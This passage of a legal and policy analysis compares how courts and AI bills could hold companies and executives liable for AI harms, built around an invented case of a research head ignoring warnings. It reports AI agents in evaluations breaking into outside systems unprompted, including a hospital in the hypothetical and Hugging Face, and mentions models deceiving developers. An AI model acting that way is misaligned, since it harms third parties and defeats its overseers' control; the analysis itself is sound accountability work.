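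An invented case helps to compare these duties. Helen Marsh is head of research at an AI company. Two engineers email her that agents in one of her evaluations are getting into outside computer systems. One system belongs to a hospital, and the engineers warn that a patient could die if the agents disrupt it. Marsh could pause the evaluation with a single message. She reads the email, doesn't answer it and tells nobody. Nine days later the agents crash the hospital's systems, and a patient in intensive care dies.

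### What a court has to find

To hold Marsh liable, a court would generally have to find that she had a duty to act, that she knew of the danger or should have foreseen it, that she had the power to prevent the harm, and that her inaction caused it.

American and English law impose no general duty to protect strangers, so the riders who walked past the trapped man on the escalator near Boston probably committed no crime. A duty can come from a statute, a contract, a relationship such as a parent's with a child, or having created the danger. Marsh's job gives her duties to her employer, but those don't automatically extend to a hospital patient. The stronger argument against her is that she was running the evaluation that put the patient at risk.

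The email makes the danger easy to foresee. Without it, a prosecutor could struggle, as an English case shows. In 2012 the optometrist Honey Rose examined a boy but did not look properly at the images of the back of his eyes, which showed signs of the condition that killed him five months later. In 2017 the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction for manslaughter. It held that the jury should have considered what a reasonable optometrist would have foreseen from the information Rose actually had, not from what a proper examination would have told her. Under that rule, Marsh would be safer if she had never opened the email. Some other laws remove this advantage by imposing a duty to find out.

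Causation is difficult to prove because the court has to judge what would have happened if the person had acted. In 2020 the Court of Appeal quashed the manslaughter conviction of Ceon Broughton, who had failed to get timely help for his girlfriend after she took a drug at a music festival. An expert had put her chance of survival with prompt treatment at 90%, and the court held that this left too much doubt for a criminal conviction. In a civil claim, anything above 50% would normally have been enough. Marsh had nine days and needed one message, so the case against her on causation is strong. If the email had arrived an hour before the crash, and the agents took two hours to shut down, there would be no case.

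Power is the element that a company controls most directly, because the company decides who may pause what.

### Responsible corporate officers

In American food and drug law, prosecutors don't have to prove that an executive knew about a violation. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court reinstated the conviction of the president of a company that had shipped misbranded and adulterated drugs, although the jury had failed to agree about the company. The court reasoned that a company can act only through individuals, and that Congress had put the burden on anyone "standing in responsible relation to a public danger", even if that person was otherwise innocent.

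The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. After finding rodents in the Baltimore warehouse too in late 1971, the agency wrote to him again. Park consulted the company's head of legal affairs, who told him that the Baltimore manager was investigating and would correct the problem. When inspectors returned in March 1972, conditions had improved, but they still found contaminated food. Park told the jury he didn't believe he could have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict 6–3.

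The government had to prove that the food was contaminated, that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the problem or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. That failure also established the causal link, so the jury did not have to work out what would have happened if he had tried harder. The U.S. Supreme Court said his main duty was to put measures in place so that violations would not occur. Mostly the same people handled sanitation in both cities, so the Philadelphia letter gave Park reason to doubt the subordinates he was relying on.

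An executive can raise powerlessness as a defence. If he produces evidence that he could not have prevented or corrected the violation, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he could. The president of a large company is not necessarily powerless. The court observed that even if nobody could control daily conditions in Acme's 874 shops, its president might still be able to keep 16 warehouses clean.

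Park was fined $50 on each of five counts. The law also allowed up to a year in prison for a first offence. In 2015 a judge sentenced two executives of an Iowa egg company to three months each in prison after a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had no evidence that either man knew the eggs were contaminated.

The three dissenting justices in Park's case largely accepted the majority's standard but thought the trial judge had never explained it to the jury. He had told jurors to convict if Park had "a responsible relation to the situation", which the dissenters considered circular. An AI law that punished "responsible" executives without specifying what made them responsible would have the same problem.

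A jury could easily convict Marsh under a rule like this, but no such rule covers her. The doctrine applies only under particular statutes, mainly on food, drugs and pollution. Slabe argues that no existing offence squarely fits what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, because an AI is not a legal person. He also notes that the Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties. Congress could probably extend the doctrine to AI with fines or short sentences, but a ten-year sentence would be much harder to defend without proof of fault.

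### Oversight duties in Delaware

Shareholders can sometimes sue directors for ignoring a danger. In Delaware, the legal home of OpenAI, Anthropic and many other American companies, lawyers call this a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case about a health care company. Directors can breach their duty by making no good-faith effort to set up a system that reports the company's central risks to the board, or by having such a system and consciously ignoring what they learn from it. The shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company and not to the people harmed.

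*Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) concerned the board of Blue Bell, a company that made little besides ice cream, which had no system for monitoring food safety. The company's tests found listeria, a dangerous bacterium, five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. According to the complaint, managers knew about the results but the board never heard of them. The board's minutes for 2014 record only one discussion of sanitation, in which a manager told directors that an outside audit had gone well. Three people died in the outbreak that followed.

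The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because Blue Bell's board apparently had no committee, schedule or reporting rule for food safety. The directors replied that government inspectors visited the plants and that managers regularly discussed operations with the board. The court found neither answer good enough, since managers at any company discuss operations with their boards. The case later settled for $60 million.

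Boeing's directors have faced such claims twice, with different results. After the two 737 MAX crashes, shareholders alleged that the board had no means of overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warnings between the two. In 2021 the judge, Morgan Zurn, let most of the case proceed (The D&O Diary, 2021). The case settled for $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety.

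In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet, and shareholders sued again. Their complaint included 95 pages of warnings from reports to the board and its committees. Zurn (2026) dismissed the case in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. By then, directors were discussing aircraft safety at every board meeting, and the safety committee had met at least 23 times in about two and a half years. Zurn quoted Boeing's argument that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is," and refused to treat thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty.

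The second suit failed because the shareholders could not show bad faith, which requires directors to know that they are neglecting their duties. Courts presume good faith, and a sincere effort defeats the claim even if it fails. Even gross negligence, which in Delaware means something close to recklessness, does not count as bad faith. Judges set this high standard because a bad outcome makes earlier decisions look worse than they were, and they do not want to second-guess directors in hindsight. The standard also keeps directors from being punished for asking to see more bad news.

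Zurn also distinguished legal risk from business risk. Directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, but they have wide discretion over lawful risks. A warning counts as a red flag only if it shows that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious trouble, and the trouble must resemble what later happened.

This distinction weakens the duty considerably for AI companies, since few laws forbid training a dangerous model. A board that received careful safety reports every month and always voted to continue would probably be safe from a Caremark claim. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, whose firm represented Boeing and its directors, recommend clear escalation channels and records of follow-up, partly as a defence against lawsuits. The advice is useful even if a company follows it only to protect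 itself, because the same records show who ignored a warning.

Marsh is an executive, not a director, which used to make a claim against her less certain. In the 2021 Boeing case, the judge dismissed the claims against officers but let those against directors go ahead, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. Two years later, Laster (2023) held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that officers owe a duty of oversight too. Shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, McDonald's global head of human resources, of ignoring years of complaints about sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself.

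Under that ruling, an officer must try in good faith to learn of problems in her own area, and must deal with red flags or report them upward. Goodwin (2023) quotes the judge's warning that an officer with credible evidence of lawbreaking cannot dismiss it as "not in my area." The Washington Legal Foundation (2023) called the extension of this duty to officers "arguably unprecedented." An officer is still liable only if she acted in bad faith.

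*Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1* (Laster, 2023) dismissed the claim against Fairhurst five weeks after that ruling because the shareholders had not first asked the board to sue him. They had argued that asking would be pointless while the directors were also defendants, but by then the claims against the directors had failed. The board therefore usually decides whether to sue an officer, and it may not want a trial about what it knew.

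Marsh read a warning about her own evaluation and told nobody, which is close to the conduct described in the McDonald's ruling. But the company or its shareholders would have to show that she consciously ignored the warning, and that her failure was sustained, systematic or striking enough to amount to bad faith. If she had replied that she would look into it the following week, she might well escape liability.

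### Senior managers in British finance

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to trace failures at banks to individual bankers. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016, assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong. Each senior manager at a financial firm has a statement of responsibilities that sets out the parts of the business she answers for. Larger firms also keep a map of how these responsibilities fit together, so a regulator investigating a failure can find out which manager was responsible for that area.

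The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that regulators can act against a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a regulatory breach in her area. They do not have to show bad faith. Parliament first planned to make managers prove that their steps were reasonable, but moved the burden of proof to the regulators before the regime started. The penalties include public censure, an unlimited fine and a ban from senior posts. A separate offence carries up to seven years in prison. A senior manager commits it if she makes a decision, or does not try to prevent one, knowing that it could cause a bank to fail, her conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected, and the bank then fails.

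Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer of the British bank TSB, is a useful example for technology companies. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly afterwards. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined Abarca £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that the bank checked whether its supplier was ready to run the system. He had not written the faulty software or hidden a warning.

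British regulators have applied the same regime to AI without creating a special post for it. *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* (Noon, 2026) explains that the manager responsible for retail lending also answers for the AI used in lending decisions, even if nobody has updated her job description. The regulators had asked firms whether AI needed its own designated responsibility, and most of the feedback opposed it. Addleshaw Goddard expect attention to fall on the chief operations officer, who usually runs technology, but doubt that other managers could therefore avoid responsibility for their own areas.

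What counts as a reasonable step is less clear when a manager cannot see how a tool reaches its answers. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard imagines a manager who approves an AI tool after good test results, although advisers have warned her that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. She adds imperfect safeguards. The tool gives 95% of customers the same result as before, but much faster, and fails the other 5% badly. A firm with 10,000 cases a month would then have 500 customers with serious complaints. The lawyers think she has a strong argument that she is not personally culpable, but call the point arguable under the present rules.

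In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, to clarify this by the end of the year. In October the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good and poor practice from its work with firms. The lawyer David Rundle complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples did little to clarify what regulators expect. In November the FCA set out its expectations for AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Its central message, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), was that a firm and its senior managers keep their obligations when an agent does the work.

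The regime is also becoming lighter. Katten's *Streamlining Senior Manager Accountability* (2026) reports that the FCA confirmed a package of reforms in April. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) described a bill in the House of Lords that would remove the more prescriptive requirements from statute. Less paperwork need not weaken accountability if firms must still record who is responsible for what.

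Marsh does not work for a financial firm, so the regime does not cover her. If it did, she would find it very hard to defend nine days of silence as a reasonable step. The regulator could still act only if the company had broken a rule, and far fewer rules apply to an AI laboratory than to a bank. Copying the British regime without writing rules for AI development would let regulators identify the responsible person but leave them few grounds for a charge.

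### Personal certification

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify every quarterly and annual report. They state that they have reviewed the report, that they know of no material falsehood in it, and that they have assessed the controls meant to bring them important information. If they know that the report is false, a prosecutor can charge them with signing a false statement and does not have to prove that they had a duty to act, as a charge based on an omission would require.

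An executive who knowingly certifies a report that does not meet the act's requirements faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the certification was wilful. Honest ignorance is a defence. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the act. A jury acquitted him in 2005 after he maintained that subordinates had hidden a huge accounting fraud from him. Weston Smith, one of the company's former finance chiefs, pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification and received a 27-month sentence.

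Under another section of the act, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and finance chief must return the bonuses and profits from selling company shares that they received in the year after the faulty accounts were published. This applies even if they neither took part in the misconduct nor knew about it. Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed in 2011 to return $2.8 million, although the securities regulator had not accused him of taking part in the fraud.

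Marsh signs no certificate under the act. The engineers' warning would matter to the executives who sign one only if it concerned something investors needed to know. But many companies ask lower-level managers to sign internal certificates that the chief executive can rely on. An AI company could require Marsh to certify every Friday that she had passed on or acted on every written safety warning. She would then have had to sign a false certificate at the end of the first week to keep the engineers' email to herself.

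### Manslaughter

Gross negligence manslaughter is the most serious charge Marsh might face in an English court. The prosecution must prove that she owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, that the breach created a serious and obvious risk of death that a reasonable person would have foreseen, and that the breach contributed significantly to the death. The jury must also consider her conduct bad enough to be criminal. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. There is no special defence, so a defendant usually argues that one of these elements is missing or that she was careless but not grossly negligent.

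Peter Kite ran an English outdoor activities company. Two instructors left one of its centres and wrote to warn him that its safety standards were so poor that a child might die. Several months later, in March 1993, four teenagers from a school party died while canoeing in Lyme Bay. A jury convicted Kite of manslaughter in 1994, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison, which an appeal court reduced to two. Kite had a written warning and the power to act on it, and his company was small enough that he couldn't plausibly blame anyone else.

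Prosecutors do much worse against large organisations. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Captains had asked for lights that would show whether the doors were shut, and managers had refused. A manslaughter trial of the company and several managers collapsed in 1990 because the evidence did not show that any one senior person was sufficiently at fault. Parliament later made it easier to convict organisations through the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, but the offence it created does not apply to individuals.

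Some Australian laws punish both employers and their officers when negligence causes a workplace death. Slabe, who worked on such offences as a policy adviser, writes that employers face fines in the tens of millions and officers up to 25 years in prison. Whether a hospital patient's death would count depends on how far the statute extends an employer's duties to people other than its workers. All these offences also require a death. If the hospital had switched to paper records in time and saved the patient, Marsh would have behaved just as badly but could not be charged with manslaughter.

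### The same warning without the power to pause

Now suppose that only the chief executive could pause the evaluation, and that Marsh could do no more than tell him about the email. The table treats each law as if it covered an AI company and its head of research.

| Law | Marsh could pause the work | Marsh could only report |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine | Probably guilty, without proof of bad faith | Probably not guilty, because she lacked the authority to prevent the harm |
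| Delaware oversight duty | Liable if she consciously ignored the warning | Still liable if she consciously failed to report it |
| Senior managers regime | Liable, if the company broke a rule in her area | Liable only for failing to escalate |
| Personal certification | Guilty if she knowingly signed a false statement | The same |
| Gross negligence manslaughter | Possibly guilty | Probably not guilty, because causation is much harder to prove |

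Certification is the only one of these duties that does not depend on power. Marsh could refuse to sign a false statement even without the power to pause work, as Allan McDonald refused to sign off on the Challenger launch.

Causation becomes harder to prove because it now depends on what the chief executive would have done. Suppose a pause in the first week had a 95% chance of saving the patient, and an 80% chance of being ordered by the chief executive if Marsh had told him. The chance that her report would have saved the patient is then 76% (0.95 × 0.8). That would normally be enough in a civil claim, but it is well below the 90% that failed to support Broughton's conviction.

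The chief executive has a good defence too, since he never saw the email. He did not consciously ignore a warning, so he did not act in bad faith. Under the Laster ruling, a board could rely on Marsh in good faith if it had no reason to suspect she was neglecting her job. He could also cite Rose's case and argue that nobody with his information would have foreseen the death. Nobody who knew about the danger could stop the work. OpenAI's leaders were in a milder version of this situation when they restarted the evaluations on 7 July.

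The responsible corporate officer doctrine and the British regime offer the best chance of holding the chief executive liable, because both can punish him for failing to build a system that would have brought him the email. The prosecutor made this argument about Park, whose sanitation system had failed three times and who was, by his own account, the person responsible for changing it.

Allowing executives to plead powerlessness also gives them a reason to surrender their power to halt work. A chief executive who worries about prosecution could transfer that power to a committee whose members cannot act alone. A law could discourage this by requiring the company to name one person with authority to halt each evaluation, training run and release, and by treating the chief executive as that person if the company names nobody.

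The same person therefore needs to have both the authority to halt the work and the liability. If Marsh is liable but cannot pause the work, she becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, and if she can pause it without being liable, her easiest option is to ignore the email. The document that makes her answerable for the evaluation should also give her the power to stop it, and anyone who later takes that power away should become answerable in her place.

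## Liability in AI laws and bills

Several duties that would have made Helen Marsh liable did not apply to her, because legislators wrote them for food companies and banks. Three American states have passed laws specifically for AI developers, and members of Congress and campaigners have proposed many more. Some proposals would make a company pay for harm its models cause. Others would make it pay for lacking a safeguard, even if no harm followed. A few would punish individuals for building a dangerous system or ignoring a warning about one.

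### California, New York and Illinois

California passed its frontier AI law in September 2025, and New York followed. On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The main duties in all three laws fall on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

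Each of these developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risk, how it reviews those assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how its internal governance ensures that staff follow the rules. None of the three laws requires a framework to name someone responsible for decisions or to give anyone the power to halt work.

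The duty to comply turns a firm promise, such as one to halt training at a certain threshold, into a legal obligation. But a company can change the promise, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. In the week a model reaches the threshold, the company could drop its promise to halt and not publish its reasons until a month later.

The details below come from the copy of *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

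| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
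| Who can sue for the penalty | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Who pays it | The company | The company | The company |

Legislators reduced the penalties before the laws took effect. California's maximum was originally $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's limits had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. At the illustrative pause cost of $2 million an hour, a $1 million penalty equals the cost of a half-hour pause in training. The fine alone would deter very little, although an attorney general might find several violations in one episode and no company wants to be sued over safety.

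The reporting rules mostly apply after someone has been hurt. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers theft of model weights or loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to elicit deception. The same committee noted that amendments had narrowed parts of this definition to incidents that result in actual harm.

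In Marsh's case, the engineers' email would probably not have obliged her company to report anything. The act requires a developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death. But unless the agents had also deceived the company, no critical safety incident would have occurred until the patient died.

Executives are not personally liable for the penalties. New York and Illinois require developers to file the names of three contacts, but these people only have to receive inquiries, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Illinois comes closest to examining who has authority, because its auditors must assess how the company designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for carrying out its framework. An auditor could report that the head of safety has no power to stop a training run. The company would have to publish that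 report, with redactions, but it would have broken the law only if its framework promised the head of safety that power.

An early version of the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would have gone further by requiring a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. Legislators dropped the perjury provision before they passed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

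*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the centre-right think tank AEI, defends the states' approach, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good reason to let companies choose their own tests and safeguards, but a weaker one for leaving out the decision owner, because a rule that somebody must have the power to halt a training run would not go out of date with the next model.

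### Strict liability for catastrophes

State penalties go to the state, so victims must rely on ordinary lawsuits. Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI. Slabe points out that it instead formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage, which made commercial sense for a smaller company that depends on the wider industry. A victim without such a relationship would usually have to prove that the developer was careless, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's logs.

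The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would remove this burden. A developer would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, meaning that it would pay however careful it had been. It could not plead that the model acted on its own or did something unexpected. The harm must reach at least one of these levels, in a single event or over 12 months:

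- 100 deaths;
- 500 serious injuries;
- $1 billion in property damage;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

The bill would cover only general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations and powerful enough to cause such harm. Victims could sue individually or as a class, and attorneys general could seek civil penalties. Universities, users and businesses that build on someone else's model would be exempt, and a developer could not use a contract to shift its liability to them.

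If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, victims could recover all their damages from any one of them. Suppose one company trains a model, a second develops it further, and the resulting model causes $2 billion of damage. The victims could recover the full $2 billion from the first company, which could then claim $1.4 billion from the second if a court put the second company's share at 70%.

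The usual objection to strict liability is that a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one, which could discourage useful research. Arguing against strict criminal liability, Slabe observes that society normally reserves strict liability for activities with a narrow benefit, such as transporting nuclear waste, and that the benefits of AI are much broader. He is more sympathetic to Gabriel Weil's proposal that civil law treat frontier AI development like keeping wild animals.

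Supporters of strict liability argue that it rewards precautions no court would think to demand. If a $5 million safeguard cuts the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point, it saves $10 million on average. A strictly liable developer should buy it even if none of its rivals has. Under a negligence rule, the developer might skip it and argue that it had followed normal industry practice. This reasoning assumes that the developer could pay the $1 billion.

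The model bill would make a developer that publishes weights liable for five years for what other people do with them or with models derived from them. The developer has no control over this later use, though it did choose to publish. The bill limits this liability to reasonably foreseeable harm, so it is closer to a negligence rule than the liability for models a company keeps to itself is.

### Lower thresholds in Congress

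Most AI accidents will kill far fewer than 100 people. The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act has a clause aimed at these smaller harms. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The break-in at Hugging Face fits that description well, since nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack it. The clause's effect would depend on whether the final text lets developers avoid liability by showing that they took reasonable care.

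In October 2026, Rep. Lori Trahan proposed a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties need this help more than customers do. The patient in Marsh's case had never bought anything from her company or agreed to its terms.

An older bill, the AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Dick Durbin (D-Illinois), would treat AI systems as products. A developer would be liable for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. A business that deploys a system could also be liable if it substantially modified or deliberately misused it. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objected that this bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's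 *AI LEAD Act*, replies that the bill prescribes no particular steps, so companies stay free to innovate and have a reason to do it safely.

All these proposals attach liability to harm, so a company that ignores a warning owes nothing under them if no harm follows. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would instead penalize a missing safeguard. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action bipartisan House bill* describes a duty to maintain the technical ability to shut down, slow or suspend the most advanced models, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. That daily maximum is 20 times California's maximum for a single violation. But a company can maintain the ability to shut down a model without anyone being obliged to use it.

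### Slabe's offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe's proposal bases liability on both harm and missing safeguards. He wants to convict the company for failing to prevent what its AI did, because he thinks damages only move money between two parties and don't condemn the conduct. A criminal court could also order the company to withdraw a model, or put the company on probation and make it build a compliance programme under supervision.

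His model is a British offence from 2023. If someone associated with a large organisation commits fraud to benefit it, the organisation is guilty unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. In the AI version, the prosecution would have to prove two things:

1. An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute. Nobody has to prove that the system knew or intended anything.
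2. The defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment includes internal use, so a break-in during an evaluation would count.

The company would then avoid conviction only by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Under the British offence, it has to prove this on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it more likely than not did so.

The reversed burden could decide a close case. A jury that thought there was a 40% chance that the company's precautions were reasonable would convict under Slabe's rule. If the prosecution had to prove carelessness beyond reasonable doubt, the same jury would acquit, because a 60% chance of carelessness falls far short of that standard. Slabe reverses the burden because the company holds the evidence. American law generally allows a legislature to make a defendant prove a defence, as long as the prosecution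 still proves every element of the crime.

A rival proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would treat an AI system like an employee, so that the company answers for whatever the system does. Slabe objects that the company would then be equally guilty however good its safeguards were. A court would also have to infer a guilty state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, which could be hard to prove.

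The offence Slabe proposes is difficult to apply because nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable precaution in AI. A developer could hardly know in advance whether its sandbox was good enough. Slabe expects prosecutions to examine safeguards in public and gradually establish a standard, though the first few defendants would suffer for the lack of one. The uncertainty matters less once a company has received a warning. Marsh's company would struggle to defend nine days of inaction, whatever the right sandbox design.

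Slabe doesn't expect many convictions. He wants the offence to change how companies behave, and he thinks a strict criminal offence would be politically messy and unfair to careful laboratories. Criminal penalties may be politically easier than they look, at least where children are involved. In April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act, which includes criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots sexually exploit minors or urge them to harm themselves (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

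The proposal does not hold individuals liable. A fine on Marsh's company would hurt its shareholders and perhaps her career, but the court would not have to decide who had read the email.

### Twenty years in prison for building superintelligence

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would imprison anyone who attempts to violate or get around its prohibitions for up to 20 years, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Sanders and Casar compare this term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolution.

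The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than most people would. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity also qualifies. The first part of the definition is close to the usual meaning of AGI, so the bill would make an AGI project a crime in itself.

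Such a law punishes the act of building superintelligence, so the prosecution would not need to prove that there was a victim, a warning or a faulty safeguard. Some cases would be simple, because a company that openly announces such a project has supplied much of the evidence. The court also would not have to decide whether a disaster was foreseeable, which is an advantage if the disaster might leave no functioning courts.

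But suppose an engineer starts a training run that everyone expects to fall short of the definition, and the finished model meets it. The summary does not specify what she must have known to be guilty, or whether a junior engineer risks the same sentence as the chief executive. A fairer version would make it a crime to continue once a test had shown that the model met the definition. That would turn part of the ban into a duty to stop, and would put the risk of prison on whoever could order the halt.

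The bill is meant to stop research, so it is strange to object that it would chill research. But the pause could also stop work that has little to do with superintelligence, depending on what counts as "advanced". The sponsors answer that the pause would end when the agency was ready, but the bill gives developers no control over how long that takes.

Sanders's bill is unlikely to become law soon. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) said in early September that the bill's support was unclear and its full text was not yet public. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs* predicted strong opposition from business-friendly Democrats and Republicans aligned with Trump, but said the AI companies' own warnings might persuade some politicians.

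### The Hawley and Murphy bill on hacking

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a narrower bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. That law was written with human hackers in mind, and Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found that it may be unclear how the law applies when an agent breaks into a system without being instructed to. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said that the lack of human intent makes such cases hard to prosecute.

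The bill would create criminal and civil liability for both operators and developers, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, set out the separate tests:

- An operator is liable if she knows that her agent will recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer is liable if it fails to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knows or should know that its agent is able to hack.

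OpenAI was both developer and operator in the Hugging Face case. It knew that its agents might be able to hack, because the evaluation was testing that ability. A prosecutor would therefore have focused on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Almost any frontier developer will be in the same position, since a model that writes good software can usually find flaws in it too, so the foreseeability test implied by "should know" will rarely protect anyone.

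This worries people who build hacking agents for defensive purposes. A company that sells an agent to find weaknesses in its customers' software knows that the agent can hack. Because the bill includes the word "reasonable", a developer that confines its agents to systems they have permission to test should be safe. A small research group may still find it hard to predict what a jury would consider reasonable, and it could face a criminal charge if it guesses wrong.

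The two tests fall somewhat short of Murphy's claim that executives could go to prison if their products cause damage. "Developer" will normally mean a company, which can't be imprisoned. To convict an executive, prosecutors would have to show that she personally operated the agents, took part in the developer's offence or conspired with others. Conspiracy requires an agreement, which is hard to find when an executive only left an email unanswered. If the sponsors want executives to answer for missing safeguards, they should define which executive is liable and what she must have failed to do.

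Of the proposals in Congress, this one still comes closest to punishing a failure to stop. Once the two engineers had told Marsh what the agents were doing, she could hardly deny knowing that the agents would probably cause damage by hacking. If a court treated her as the operator, letting the evaluation run would be the offence. Her legal risk would grow each day she ignored the engineers' warning.

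Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported that Hawley's call for new AI rules put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. A Democratic cosponsor helps, but the bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### An investor's case for executive liability

Giorgos Tsetis, an investor in Anthropic and xAI, has made a broader argument for personal liability. He co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair growth supplements, and ran it under laws that hold the people in charge responsible for unsafe products. In the Fortune commentary *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) argues that AI executives stand to make billions from decisions that could endanger everybody else, while risking nothing personally if they are wrong. He argues that fines don't correct this because a company can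 treat them as "just another line item".

He wants consequences for leaders who know a system poses serious risks and release it anyway, who underfund safety teams or ignore their warnings, or who hide problems from regulators and the public. He would not punish every failure, and he leaves open whether the consequences should be civil or criminal.

Most of the bills do not cover ignoring a safety team's warning. Tsetis also responds to the claim that liability would stifle innovation. He says that personal liability made him look for dangers that were not on any checklist and make sure he heard bad news early, and that the resulting trust helped his business grow.

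His experience deserves some weight, particularly because he has invested in the companies he wants to constrain. But it is one man's account of a successful business, and supplements are much easier to test than frontier models.

Foreseeability is a serious problem for the part of his proposal about releasing risky systems. Anthropic and OpenAI say publicly that their technology carries serious risks, so a loosely worded law could expose their leaders to liability every time they released a system. The part about ignored warnings is easier to draft. A court can establish whether a named executive received a specific warning, had the power to act on it and did nothing. Requiring proof of that power would also protect a safety chief who had urged a halt that only the chief executive could order.

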